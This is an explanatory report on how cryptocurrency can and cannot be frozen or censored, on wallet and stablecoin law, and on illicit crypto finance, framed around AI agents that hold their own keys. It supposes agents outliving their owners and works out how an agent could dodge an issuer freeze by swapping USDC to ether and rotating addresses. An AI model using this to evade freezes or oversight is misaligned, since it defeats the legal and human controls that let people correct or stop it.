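Most people use DeFi through a website, and the company that runs the site can block them. After the US sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, a prankster used it to send small, unsolicited amounts of ether to well-known people. Aave, a lending service, then blocked some of them from its site, including the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. Such blocks barely affect an agent, because software can call the contract without the website.

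An agent needs a node, a computer connected to the blockchain's network, to pass on its transactions. Many developers rent access to nodes from companies such as Infura and Alchemy, which both blocked requests involving Tornado Cash in 2022. A blocked agent can switch to another provider, which may only require changing a web address in its settings. It can also run its own node on a computer with a few terabytes of storage.

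Administrator keys are a stronger form of control. Allen and colleagues repeat the common complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Developers often keep a key or a multisignature wallet that can pause a service or replace its code. Aave froze the affected markets after the Binance thieves borrowed from it.

Administrators used such a key after the 2022 theft of about $320 million from Wormhole, a bridge. The thief had put some of the money into vaults run through Oasis, a DeFi service. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis to help recover it, and the administrators changed the code so that about $225 million of the thief's collateral could go to another wallet. The thief's private key could not prevent this because the coins were in a contract that other people could change.

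Some projects limit these powers on purpose. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) gives the example of Curve, a trading service, whose emergency committee can stop the creation of new reward tokens but can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. Some contracts, such as Tornado Cash's pools, have no administrator at all.

### Delay and exclusion on Ethereum

Validators and block builders can leave a transaction out of their blocks. Relays pass blocks from builders to validators, and after the Tornado Cash sanctions, several relays refused blocks containing transactions from sanctioned addresses. Relays with this policy delivered 79 percent of Ethereum's blocks on the peak day in November 2022, but their share then fell for a time as validators switched to other relays.

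Most of those blocks didn't exclude anything. After the sanctions, Tornado Cash had about 650 deposits and withdrawals a week, and Ethereum produces 50,400 blocks a week, so only about 1 block in 80 would have contained one even without filtering.

If a share c of blocks leaves out a transaction, and each block is an independent draw, the average wait is

12 ÷ (1 − c) seconds

If 79 percent of blocks exclude a transaction, its average wait is about 57 seconds instead of 12. The chance that it is still waiting after ten minutes, or 50 blocks, is 0.79⁵⁰, about 1 in 130,000. Actual delays were shorter on average. Researchers led by Anton Wahrstätter found that Tornado Cash transactions waited about 29 seconds in November 2022, up from about 16 in August.

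Validators can exclude a transaction for good only if those with most of the deposited ether reject other validators' blocks that contain it. They did not do this in 2022, and removing Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in 2025 took away the main reason for filtering its transactions. Bitcoin works similarly. When the mining pool F2Pool left out a few transactions from sanctioned addresses in 2023, other miners included them.

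### Networks with one operator, and bridges

Most x402 payments are made on Base, where a single system run by Coinbase, called a sequencer, puts transactions in order. A sequencer's operator can make it skip transactions from an address or shut it down. In June 2024 the operator of Linea, another network built on Ethereum, halted it for about an hour after thieves robbed an exchange there.

If the sequencer ignores a user's transaction, the user can submit it through a contract on Ethereum instead. The network's rules then require the transaction to go through within about 12 hours on Base and 24 hours on Arbitrum. This protects the user only as long as nobody changes the rules.

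Arbitrum's Security Council showed in October 2026 that it can move funds without the holder's approval. Nine of its 12 elected members must agree to emergency action. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) explains that the council temporarily replaced the Ethereum contract that passes messages to Arbitrum. The new version let the council submit transfers from the thieves' address without a signature. The network then moved ether and ARB out of that address as if the thieves had sent them.

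An agent that keeps ether on such a network holds a claim on ether locked in a contract on Ethereum, so its balance depends on whoever can replace the network's contracts. No equivalent committee has power over ether held on Ethereum itself.

Bridge operators can also trap money on one side of a bridge. During the Balancer theft in November 2025, the board that governs Gnosis's bridge temporarily stopped several major tokens from leaving, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*. Honest users could not withdraw those tokens either.

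### When a chain changes its own ledger

Ethereum's best-known intervention followed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the fund's code to divert 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million at the time. The DAO's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, which gave the community time to debate how to respond.

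On July 20, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could get refunds. The change did not undo anyone else's payments. People who thought the ledger should never change kept running the old software, and their version survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

After the Bybit theft in 2025, some people called for the Ethereum community to intervene again. Developers answered that the stolen ether was not locked this time and had already begun to spread through other services. Undoing the theft would also have undone many honest payments.

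In May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, a newer blockchain. Within hours, Sui's validators froze about $162 million of it by refusing to process the thief's transactions. The other $60 million or so had already moved to Ethereum. Under Sui's rules at the time, a transaction needed signatures from validators with two-thirds of the voting power, so validators with slightly more than a third could block it by refusing to sign. On Ethereum, excluding a payment from even 79 percent of blocks could only delay it. A week after the freeze, Sui's validators and others with deposited coins voted, with 90.9 percent in favor, to move the frozen money into a recovery wallet without the thief's signature.

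The operators of Cronos reversed whole blocks after the Tectonic theft in September 2026. Everyone who had received a payment in those blocks was at risk of losing it, including people with no connection to the theft.

Bitcoin has reversed blocks too, but not to recover stolen money. In August 2010 a software bug let someone create 184 billion bitcoin, and miners erased the coins within a day by switching to corrected software. After thieves took 7,000 bitcoin from Binance in 2019, the exchange considered asking miners to rewrite the ledger but dropped the idea.

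### Can accounts "never be frozen"?

Marino and Juels's claim that accounts "can never be frozen" is roughly true of bitcoin and of ether held on Ethereum under the owner's own key. Validators can delay a payment. Ethereum changed its ledger in 2016 to recover stolen money and could in principle do so again, but it has not done so since, even after a $1.5 billion theft.

The claim that no one can freeze cryptocurrency is false for USDC, which makes up nearly all the value of x402 payments. Marino and Juels mention stablecoins as a way around the controls at exchanges, because identity checks on stablecoin users can be lax. But an issuer can freeze funds without knowing who holds them, since it needs only the address.

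Which assets are stolen can therefore matter more than how quickly anyone responds. Over 40 percent of the money stolen from Binance was in places where issuers and others could freeze it, compared with about 4 percent of the money stolen from Bybit, which was almost entirely ether and its derivatives. The $2.4 billion that the Binance thieves still held was in assets with no issuer, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

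A holder can avoid a freeze by swapping stablecoins for ether before the issuers act. The Binance thieves exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether in nearly 20 minutes, a loss of about 12 percent. Issuers froze the next $175 million before the thieves could swap it. *Binance’s $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes the loss as the price of moving out of assets that can be frozen, though it also reflects the size of the trade and the risk to the buyers. The loss would probably be larger if the professional traders who bought the stablecoins had to screen them first.

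The thieves also used one wallet to deposit 60 million USDT with Aave and borrow about 19,760 ETH, worth roughly $46 million. If they never repay the loan, they will lose about 23 percent of the deposit's value, but they will keep ether that a freeze on the wallet can't affect.

An agent with small bills could avoid a freeze much more cheaply because it is not in a hurry. Suppose it earns $178 in USDC each week, immediately swaps it for ether, and swaps back only what it needs just before paying its host. At a pool fee of 0.3 percent, the two swaps cost about $1.07 a week, plus network fees. The issuer would have only minutes to freeze the USDC, and the agent could use a new address for the next payment. Ether's volatility is a larger cost than the fees, so an agent that does not expect a freeze has good reason to keep its savings in USDC.

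## The law on self-hosted wallets, transfers and decentralized finance

Most cryptocurrency law applies to companies that hold or move other people's money, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. It places few duties on someone who pays from a self-hosted wallet. The international model is FATF's definition of a crypto service provider. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) explains that a provider is a "natural or legal person" (a human being or an entity such as a company) whose business is to exchange, transfer or safeguard cryptocurrency for somebody else, or to help sell a new coin. People who spend their own coins aren't acting for somebody else, so they don't have to identify the recipient or report suspicious payments. They must still obey criminal law, tax law and sanctions.

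### Two transfers under the travel rule

The travel rule requires firms to pass on the names of sender and recipient with a transfer. Suppose Anna, a customer of one exchange, sends 2,000 USDC to Ben, a customer of another:

1. Anna enters Ben's name and the deposit address that his exchange gave him.
2. Her exchange finds out which company controls that address, usually by asking her or looking it up in a database.
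3. It sends Ben's exchange a private message with both names and account details. The message also contains something that identifies Anna more precisely, such as her home address or her date and place of birth.
4. It sends the USDC over the blockchain, where outsiders see only the amount and two addresses.
5. Ben's exchange compares his name with its own records, checks Anna's name against sanctions lists and credits his account. Both exchanges keep the data, typically for five years.

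Police can then get both names from either exchange.

Now suppose Anna withdraws 2,000 USDC to a self-hosted wallet. Her exchange can ask who controls the address, but there is no company at the other end to receive a message or confirm her answer. In the EU, the exchange must also check whether the wallet is hers, because the amount is over €1,000. She can prove it by signing a message with the wallet's private key or by sending a small amount from the wallet.

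If Anna then sends 500 USDC from her wallet to an AI agent, no firm takes part and nobody has to record a name. The identity records therefore stop at Anna's wallet. Investigators can still see the payment on the ledger and ask Anna whom she paid.

| Transfer | FATF standard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two exchanges | Names and identifying details; countries may require less below $1,000 or €1,000 | Applies from $3,000 | Applies to any amount |
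| From an exchange to a self-hosted wallet | Exchange asks its customer for the recipient's name | Exchange keeps a record from $3,000, with the recipient's name if it has it | Exchange asks for the name, and above €1,000 checks whether the wallet is the customer's |
| Between two self-hosted wallets | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

In the EU check, a signature shows only that someone with the key cooperated with Anna. If she gave her exchange the agent's address and the agent signed the message for her, the address would pass as her own.

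The check also applies to transfers from a self-hosted wallet to an exchange, but not to small ones. If an agent pays $178 a week directly into its host's account at an EU exchange, the exchange has to obtain the sender's name, normally by asking the host, but it doesn't have to test who controls the agent's address.

### How many countries apply the rule

FATF (2026) reported in July that 91 of the 109 countries and territories in its survey, or 83 percent, had passed travel rule laws, up from 73 percent a year earlier. Part of the increase is due to fewer countries and territories answering the survey. The number with laws rose by only six, and 91 is 78 percent of the number that answered in 2025.

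Enforcement is further behind. Of the 91 with a law, 55 had not yet issued findings or taken action against a firm over the rule. The other 36, a third of those surveyed, had some experience of enforcing it. FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new to have produced cases.

The gaps matter because the rule depends on a company at each end of a transfer. An exchange that sends Anna's details to a firm in a country without the rule may get no answer. Customers can also move to exchanges abroad, and FATF reports that some of these exchanges advise customers to hide their location or give false information.

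### US guidance and the 2020 wallet proposal

The main distinction in US regulation dates from 2013, when the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) separated users, who obtain virtual currency to buy goods or services, from exchangers and administrators, who trade or issue it as a business. Only exchangers and administrators are money transmitters, which must register with FinCEN and run controls against money laundering. Allen and colleagues cite this distinction as evidence that US regulation has gradually adapted to cryptocurrency.

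FinCEN applied the distinction to wallets in 2019. A company that holds and controls its customers' coins is a money transmitter. A person who buys things with a self-hosted wallet is not, and neither is a company that only supplies the wallet software. For shared wallets, FinCEN asks whether the company has "total independent control" of the money. A company with one key to a 2-of-3 wallet generally lacks such control, because it can't pay anyone without a second signature.

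In December 2020, FinCEN proposed stricter rules for transfers between regulated firms and self-hosted wallets. Banks and exchanges would have had to record the name and physical address of the person on the other side of any transfer above $3,000, and report transfers above $10,000 to FinCEN. The public sent thousands of comments, many of them hostile. FinCEN never adopted the rule and dropped it from its agenda in 2024.

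Opponents pointed out that a bank reports large cash withdrawals but doesn't have to find out whom the customer pays with the cash. They also noted that a smart contract has no name or physical address to record. An agent that nobody owns would have posed the same problem, and a cautious exchange might have refused to send it money.

### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, regulates the companies that issue dollar stablecoins. It takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. An issuer needs a license, must back every token with safe assets, and must publish the make-up of its reserves every month. It must also run the same kind of anti-money-laundering controls as other financial firms.

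Stablecoin issuers must be technically able to obey a lawful order to freeze, seize or destroy tokens or block their transfer. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Circle and Tether could already freeze tokens, so the main change is that licensed issuers can't give up that power. From July 2028, exchanges may offer Americans dollar stablecoins only from licensed issuers or from foreign issuers that meet similar conditions.

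The Act doesn't require stablecoin holders to identify themselves. It also can't prevent someone abroad from creating a token without a freeze function. FATF reports that Huione, the Cambodian conglomerate that the US cut off from its financial system, launched a dollar stablecoin that it advertised as impossible to freeze. Another issuer had already frozen more than $29 million in a wallet linked to Huione. Holders of such a token still rely on the issuer to keep its promise not to freeze it, and they need to find someone willing to accept the token.

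### The stalled market-structure bill

Congress has not settled how the law should treat DeFi developers. The CLARITY Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would divide oversight of cryptocurrency between the two US market regulators. It includes a version of the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, an older proposal to exempt developers from money-transmitter rules if they don't control customers' money. The House text would also protect individuals' right to keep coins in their own wallets.

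Senate Republicans released a 635-page revision of the CLARITY Act in September 2026 that changed the developer provisions, according to Ng's *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text* (2026). Two days later, the Senate refused to take up the bill. The official tally was 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026).

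The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress has not passed it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, considers a Democratic rewrite next year more likely than passage before the deadline. For now, developers have to rely on FinCEN's guidance and on prosecutors' restraint. In August 2025, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new charges of unlicensed money transmission over truly decentralized software whose developers don't control users' money. A later administration could reverse that policy.

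### The EU's 2027 ban on anonymous accounts

The EU's transfer rules have applied since December 30, 2024. From July 10, 2027, a second regulation will prohibit banks and crypto service providers from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that make transactions harder to trace, including through "anonymity-enhancing coins", a term that covers Monero and probably shielded Zcash.

The ban applies to providers, so Europeans will still be able to hold Monero in their own wallets and pay each other with it. Companies that only make wallet software are exempt. An agent would have to buy and sell such coins outside regulated EU exchanges.

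### Who operates a DeFi protocol?

A rule that binds companies is hard to apply to a smart contract that runs without one. FATF does not treat software as a service provider. It looks for a person with "control or sufficient influence" over the service that the software provides, and distinguishes three situations:

- If somebody identifiable has control, that person should need a license like any other provider.
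- If somebody has control but regulators can't find out who, the service still needs a license, though they may be unable to enforce the requirement.
- If nobody has control, FATF's standards don't apply.

The dispute is about what counts as control. The power to replace a contract's code or set its fees is strong evidence of control. FATF also suggests looking at who receives the fees, who runs the website and who holds the tokens used to vote on changes. In one of its examples, fewer than 1 percent of wallets hold a majority of the votes.

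Developers object that some people on this list can't do what the law would require. Someone who runs a website for a smart contract can block visitors but can't identify traders who call the contract directly. Supporters of regulation answer that developers shouldn't be able to avoid the law by designing a profitable service without identity checks. The Dutch court that convicted a Tornado Cash developer used similar reasoning. The objection is stronger for people who publish code and give up all power over it than for those who still collect fees and approve upgrades.

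Regulators can question a service's claim to be decentralized, as they did with the trading service Ooki DAO. Its founders transferred control from a company to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose token holders vote on decisions, and advertised the move as a way to avoid US regulation. They kept enough tokens to influence those decisions. In June 2023 a US judge held that the DAO was a "person" under commodities law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. But as FATF notes, Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so the ruling carries little weight as a precedent.

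In the US, FinCEN wrote in 2019 that the rules may apply to a decentralized application that transmits money, to its operators or to both. This goes further than FATF's standards, but FinCEN didn't explain how an application with no operator would register. The EU exempts services that run "in a fully decentralised manner" from its main crypto law but doesn't define the phrase. In Japan, a government working group proposed in December 2025 that companies whose apps connect people to decentralized exchanges might have to check customers' identities.

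Few countries have tested any of these theories. In FATF's survey, 132 of 142 countries had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that qualified as a provider. Four required such services to get a license, two had issued a license, and one had taken enforcement action.

For services that nobody controls, FATF recommends working through the companies around them, such as stablecoin issuers, exchanges and website operators. It also suggests that smart contracts could require proof of an identity check before certain transactions. An agent could meet that requirement only if a person lent it a credential.

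### The case for and against self-hosted wallets

Defenders of self-hosted wallets argue first from privacy. Payment histories are already public, so a rule that makes exchanges link names to addresses creates databases that thieves would want. A criminal who learns where a rich holder lives can threaten that person to get the key.

Their second argument is that code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But courts have allowed the government to regulate what code does when someone runs it. The argument is therefore stronger for a developer who publishes wallet software than for one who uses it to operate a payment service.

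They also point to people whom banks don't serve. The World Bank estimates that 1.3 billion adults have no financial account, and some of them lack the documents banks require. A self-hosted wallet needs no documents, but it does need a phone and an internet connection. For many of these people, having too little money is also a bigger problem than having no account.

Supporters of controls argue that checks at exchanges are much less effective if money can move freely between self-hosted wallets. No firm has a duty to report a suspicious payment between two such wallets, which FATF calls a "structural gap". Criminals can pass money through many self-hosted wallets before it reaches an exchange. In FATF's survey, 58 of 66 governments rated transfers between these wallets as high risk.

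Those ratings are opinions based on poor data. Only 31 of 133 governments collect figures on the transfers, and FATF could not produce a reliable total because the analysis companies' numbers differed so much. The evidence shows that criminals use self-hosted wallets, but not what share of the activity is criminal, so it is hard to judge whether the benefits of a stricter rule would justify the loss of privacy.

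The two sides disagree more about extending the existing checks than about the checks themselves. The EU rule is a compromise, since it requires customers to show that a self-hosted wallet is theirs but doesn't cover payments between such wallets. Requiring a name for every wallet would go much further and be hard to enforce, because software can create a new address without anyone's permission.

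### An agent that holds its own key

In practice, an agent that earns USDC and pays for its server from its own address acts as a "user", a category that FinCEN's 2013 guidance left unregulated. It buys services for itself and doesn't move anyone else's money, so the rules for money transmitters don't apply.

An AI agent may not formally be a user, because FinCEN's definition covers persons and an AI agent is not a person in law. FATF's definition of a provider also uses the word "person". If an agent began exchanging coins for customers, a regulator would therefore look for a person behind it to license. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* assumes that such a person exists, since the "legal principal remains human or institutional" when software acts. This assumption fits agents in commercial use but not one that has outlived its owner.

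So far, rules that mention AI agents by name contain little about their wallets. FATF's July update discusses agents as tools criminals may use to find flaws in smart contracts and write attacks. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting what agents can do and keeping people accountable for them. The following month, the US standards agency NIST began work on standards for agents, including ways to identify them. Fenwick finds that neither state AI laws nor the main federal proposals specifically target agents that make payments.

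### Who could be liable?

The person or company that deployed the agent is the most likely defendant. Under a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract for the person who uses it, even if no human reviewed the terms. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that they should have foreseen it.

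Criminal liability is harder to establish than civil liability. In the pyramid scheme example, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the owner intended to defraud people, while the victims might win a civil case by showing that the owner was careless.

If an agent overspends, its owner may have no one to claim the money back from. US rules limit consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers out of bank accounts. According to Fenwick, it is unsettled whether a payment counts as unauthorized when an agent disobeys its user, and these protections don't cover cryptocurrency payments.

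Whether a wallet provider needs a money-transmitter license depends on how much control it has over users' funds. Fenwick explains that a provider is unlikely to need one if its tool only carries out payments that the user has authorized in advance. A provider that holds or shares the keys, or that can pause or redirect payments, may need a license in every state where it operates. This gives providers a reason to remove features that would let them stop a malfunctioning agent. FinCEN's test of total independent control is more lenient toward shared keys, but state regulators don't have to follow it.

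A host that rents out a server doesn't transmit money, so it doesn't need a money transmitter license. It could face money laundering charges if it knew that an agent was paying with criminal proceeds. US sanctions are stricter, because the Treasury can fine an American host for dealing with a sanctioned party even if the host didn't know. A host that takes USDC therefore has a reason to screen the addresses that pay it, whether or not it asks customers for their names.

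Sometimes nobody will be liable in practice, as when an anonymous developer launches an agent, in Wu's example, and the host knew nothing about it. The agent can't be a defendant, and a fine or prison sentence wouldn't matter to it unless its designers had made it care about punishment.

The US government can still try to take an agent's money through civil forfeiture. It sues the property itself, so it doesn't have to identify or convict an owner. It must show that the money is linked to a crime, and this requirement would protect an ownerless agent that had earned its money honestly. Even if the government wins, it needs the private key or a token issuer's help to collect the money.

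## Has cryptocurrency given illicit actors an advantage over cash and banks?

No known AI agent has supported itself for long on cryptocurrency without human help, so the best evidence of how much permissionless money helps an actor that banks would refuse comes from human crime. Criminals and sanctioned states have used cryptocurrency for over a decade, but they can also use cash, a careless bank or a shell company, which exists mainly to hide who owns something. Cryptocurrency gives them an advantage only where it works better than those alternatives.

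### The newest totals

Chainalysis and TRM Labs publish the most widely quoted estimates of illicit cryptocurrency. The figures below come from Chainalysis's *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026), TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) and two news reports on Chainalysis's findings, Crowdfund Insider's *Sanctions Evasion by States Drove Crypto Crime with Nearly 700% YoY Jump* (2026) and Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*.

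| Company | Illicit total, 2024 (revised) | Illicit total, 2025 | Part received by sanctioned entities, 2025 | Illicit share of activity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | $57.2 billion | At least $154 billion | At least $104 billion | Under 1% |
| TRM Labs | $64.5 billion | $158 billion | $93 billion | 1.2% |

Payments to sanctioned entities account for nearly all of the increase. Chainalysis reports that these entities received 694 percent more than in 2024, when their total must have been about $13 billion. All other illicit activity therefore grew only from about $44 billion to $50 billion.

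Stablecoins made up 84 percent of Chainalysis's illicit total. In TRM Labs' data, they made up nearly 95 percent of the money sanctioned entities received, but $72 billion of that was in A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian ruble. Its backers want to help Russia trade despite sanctions, so Russian users have little reason to fear that the issuer will freeze their money. About $16 billion was in other stablecoins, mainly USDT, whose issuer does freeze tokens.

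### What the companies count

TRM Labs adds the value of cryptocurrency thefts to the value of transfers received, on five blockchains, by addresses it has linked to crime or sanctions. If a drug market whose address TRM Labs has identified sells $1 million of drugs for USDT, the $1 million counts once. If the market then passes the money through four wallets to a broker, TRM Labs tries to leave out those transfers because they are laundering, not new income.

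If a dealer sells $1 million of drugs for cash and then buys USDT, TRM Labs leaves that money out of its total because the blockchain shows only an ordinary purchase of USDT. It also excludes addresses that nobody has yet connected with a crime, so it calls its estimate a floor.

This is why totals for past years keep rising. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion after a year of identifying more addresses. TRM Labs first estimated the 2023 total at $34.8 billion and later at over $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. TRM's 2026 report gives $73.3 billion for the same year, more than twice the first estimate.

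Some of the counted money is not criminal in the ordinary sense. When a government sanctions an exchange, payments to it count as illicit even if the customer is buying groceries. TRM Labs notes that A7A5's volume includes state-backed trade as well as sanctions evasion. It also estimates that about 34 percent of the token's trading volume was wash trading, in which traders pass tokens among themselves to make a market look busy. If the same share applied to the $72 billion, about $24 billion of the 2025 total would be wash trading.

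### Why older estimates range from 3 to 46 percent

Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, estimated that 46 percent of bitcoin transactions, worth $76 billion a year, involved illegal activity. They started with users whose coins police had seized and a few other known cases, then looked for similar users based on who traded with whom and, separately, on behavior such as efforts to hide transactions.

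By dollar value, the illegal share was only 23 percent, because the average illegal payment was about a third as large as the average legal one.

In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2021) found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 percent of volume, once they excluded the 90 percent of transfers that had no economic meaning, such as users moving coins along chains of their own addresses. Exchanges and similar trading businesses were involved in 75 percent of the remaining volume.

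Suppose the ledger shows $1,000 of transfers. About $900 is noise, which leaves $100 of real payments, and $75 of those involve trading. The illegal part is at most $3, which can be expressed in three ways:

- 0.3 percent of everything on the ledger
- 3 percent of real payments
- 12 percent of real payments outside trading

Much of the gap between 3 and 46 percent therefore depends on what the researchers divide by. Counting dollars instead of transactions halves the higher figure, and leaving out trading quadruples the lower one. Together, these changes reduce the gap from fifteenfold to about twofold, although the two studies cover different years and measure total activity differently.

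The studies also differ in which addresses they attribute to criminals. Makarov and Schoar object that the earlier method labels an address illegal if most of its transactions are with addresses already labeled illegal, so the label can spread to addresses that only pass coins along. Their own method relies on a list of known services and attackers, so it can miss criminals.

Foley and colleagues' estimate of $76 billion looks too high. It is more than TRM Labs now reports across five blockchains for any year from 2022 to 2024, when the market was far larger. But TRM Labs counts only addresses it has identified, so the comparison does not show how large the overestimate is.

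### Banks and cash

None of these percentages measures the share of crime that uses cryptocurrency. The usual comparison is with an estimate that criminals launder 2 to 5 percent of world economic output each year, which would be $2.3 trillion to $5.9 trillion of the about $117 trillion produced in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, equal to between 1.4 and 3.5 percent of that estimated total.

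The estimate of money laundering worldwide is much weaker than the one for cryptocurrency. In 1998 the head of the International Monetary Fund described 2 to 5 percent of world GDP as a consensus range, but no measurement supported it. In 2011 the United Nations drugs and crime office estimated 2.7 percent for 2009 by combining earlier studies that relied on scattered data about drug sales and other crimes. The worldwide total is hard to measure because cash leaves no public record and each bank sees only its own part of a scheme. The same money can also appear in both estimates if it passes through cryptocurrency on its way to a bank.

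About €200 billion from foreign customers, much of it suspicious, passed through Danske Bank's Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015. That nine-year sum is more than Chainalysis's total for all illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2025. It seems safe to conclude that most laundering still happens outside cryptocurrency, but the evidence doesn't support a precise share.

A small share of all crime does not mean a small advantage for the criminals who use cryptocurrency. The advantage depends on the task:

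| Task | Main alternatives | What cryptocurrency adds |
|---|---|---|
| Remote extortion | Prepaid vouchers, bank transfers | Large, final payments from strangers |
| Theft at a distance | Fraudulent bank transfers | Less time for anyone to stop the payment |
| Cross-border transfer | Informal brokers, couriers, false invoices | Speed, and payment at any hour |
| Storage | Cash, gold, accounts in a company's name | Easy to carry and hide, but volatile or freezable |
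| Small anonymous purchases | Cash | Works online; cash is better in person |
| Large purchases | Shell companies and banks | Little, since most sellers want bank money |

### Extortion

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It is older than bitcoin. In 1989 Joseph Popp mailed thousands of infected floppy disks with a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Later, criminals accepted payment in prepaid vouchers, which they could redeem without meeting the victim, but each voucher was worth at most a few hundred dollars.

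Those methods could not have handled the $4.4 million ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021. The company would have needed 8,800 vouchers of $500 each. In $100 bills, the ransom would have weighed 44 kilograms, and somebody would have had to collect it. A bank transfer could have carried all of it, but would have required an account in somebody's name, and the bank might have stopped the payment.

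Cryptocurrency made it practical for a gang to extort millions of dollars from a company on another continent. Other changes helped, including better encryption, the sale of ready-made ransomware, and governments that left the gangs alone, but these would have been much less useful without a way to collect ransoms.

Blockchain analysts estimate that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Payments fell in 2025 even though gangs claimed about 50 percent more victims than the year before. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers, found that the share of its clients who paid fell from 85 percent in early 2019 to 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Victims could still pay in cryptocurrency, but fewer chose to, probably in part because of better backups and police action against gangs.

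Ransom payments equal only about half a percent of Chainalysis's 2025 total for illicit transactions, yet they are the clearest case of cryptocurrency making a crime possible on a new scale. The dollar total is therefore a poor guide to how much of an advantage cryptocurrency gives criminals.

### Theft, and the example of North Korea

Thieves also steal at a distance through banks. In one common fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. The FBI received complaints about $2.8 billion of such losses in 2024, about three times that year's ransom payments worldwide. But victims who notice quickly have a good chance of stopping a bank transfer. In about 3,000 cases that year, the FBI's recovery team got banks to freeze 66 percent of the money. That rate covers only cases reported in time to act, so the rate for bank fraud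 in general is lower.

North Korea has targeted both banks and cryptocurrency. In 2016 its hackers sent orders to move $951 million from the New York account of Bangladesh's central bank, according to US prosecutors. Banks stopped about $850 million before it left, and Sri Lanka returned another $20 million. The remaining $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos.

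Stealing cryptocurrency has been far more profitable for suspected North Korean hackers than stealing from banks. Greig reports Chainalysis's estimate that they caused more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026. Nearly half of that came from the Binance theft in October. Issuers and exchanges froze about 45 percent of the Binance money, but the rest was still more than 40 times what the hackers got from Bangladesh's account.

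The comparison is imperfect because a bank theft in 2026 might go differently from one in 2016. North Korea also needs more than a private key. It shelters its hackers from arrest and relies on Chinese launderers to take over the stolen coins. TRM Labs explains that the launderers settle their debt for the coins outside the blockchain, which separates the thieves from the final sale.

### Moving and storing money

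Professional launderers treat cryptocurrency as one tool among several. Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. FinCEN counted $312 billion in transactions from 2020 to 2024 that US financial firms had flagged as possible Chinese money laundering, or about $62 billion a year. Some of the flagged transactions may be innocent, but these networks clearly still use banks as well as cryptocurrency.

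A typical arrangement combines several kinds of money. A drug gang hands $100,000 in cash to a broker in Los Angeles. The broker sells the cash to a Chinese customer who wants to move more money abroad than China allows, and the customer pays in yuan inside China. The broker then pays the gang's supplier in Mexico, perhaps in USDT. Neither the cash nor the yuan crosses a border. Cryptocurrency makes the last payment faster, but the broker could also make it in pesos or goods.

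Sanctioned governments mix methods in the same way. TRM Labs describes a Chinese freight company that agreed to ship missile navigation parts to Russia and received $1.31 million from the sanctioned exchange Garantex. It also found that two exchanges, Zedcex and Zedxion, handled about $1 billion for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Their owners registered them as British companies with virtual offices, which made the business look legitimate, and filed accounts describing them as dormant.

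Cryptocurrency is easier to store than cash. A person can write the key to $10 million on a piece of paper, whereas the same sum in $100 bills weighs 100 kilograms. But holders can still be robbed. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took $30 million in the first part of 2026 by using or threatening violence against holders. A criminal who owns a company with a bank account doesn't have to guard a key, though a court can freeze the account.

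Cash also works without internet access. From December 28, 2025, to January 16, 2026, Iran's government responded to protests with near-total internet shutdowns. TRM Labs found that the country's cryptocurrency volume was about 60 percent lower than a year earlier.

### Spending it

Cash works well for small purchases in person because it needs no device, has no transaction fee and leaves no public record. Online, buyers can't use cash, and card payments identify them. Foley and colleagues argue that cryptocurrency made "black e-commerce" possible by combining some of the anonymity of cash with payment at a distance.

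Foley and colleagues leave open whether online drug markets created new sales or moved existing ones off the street. Either way, online sales are a small part of the drug trade. Darknet markets, which hide the identities of buyers and sellers, took in roughly $2 billion worldwide in 2024. Foley and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans alone spent about $100 billion on illegal drugs in 2010.

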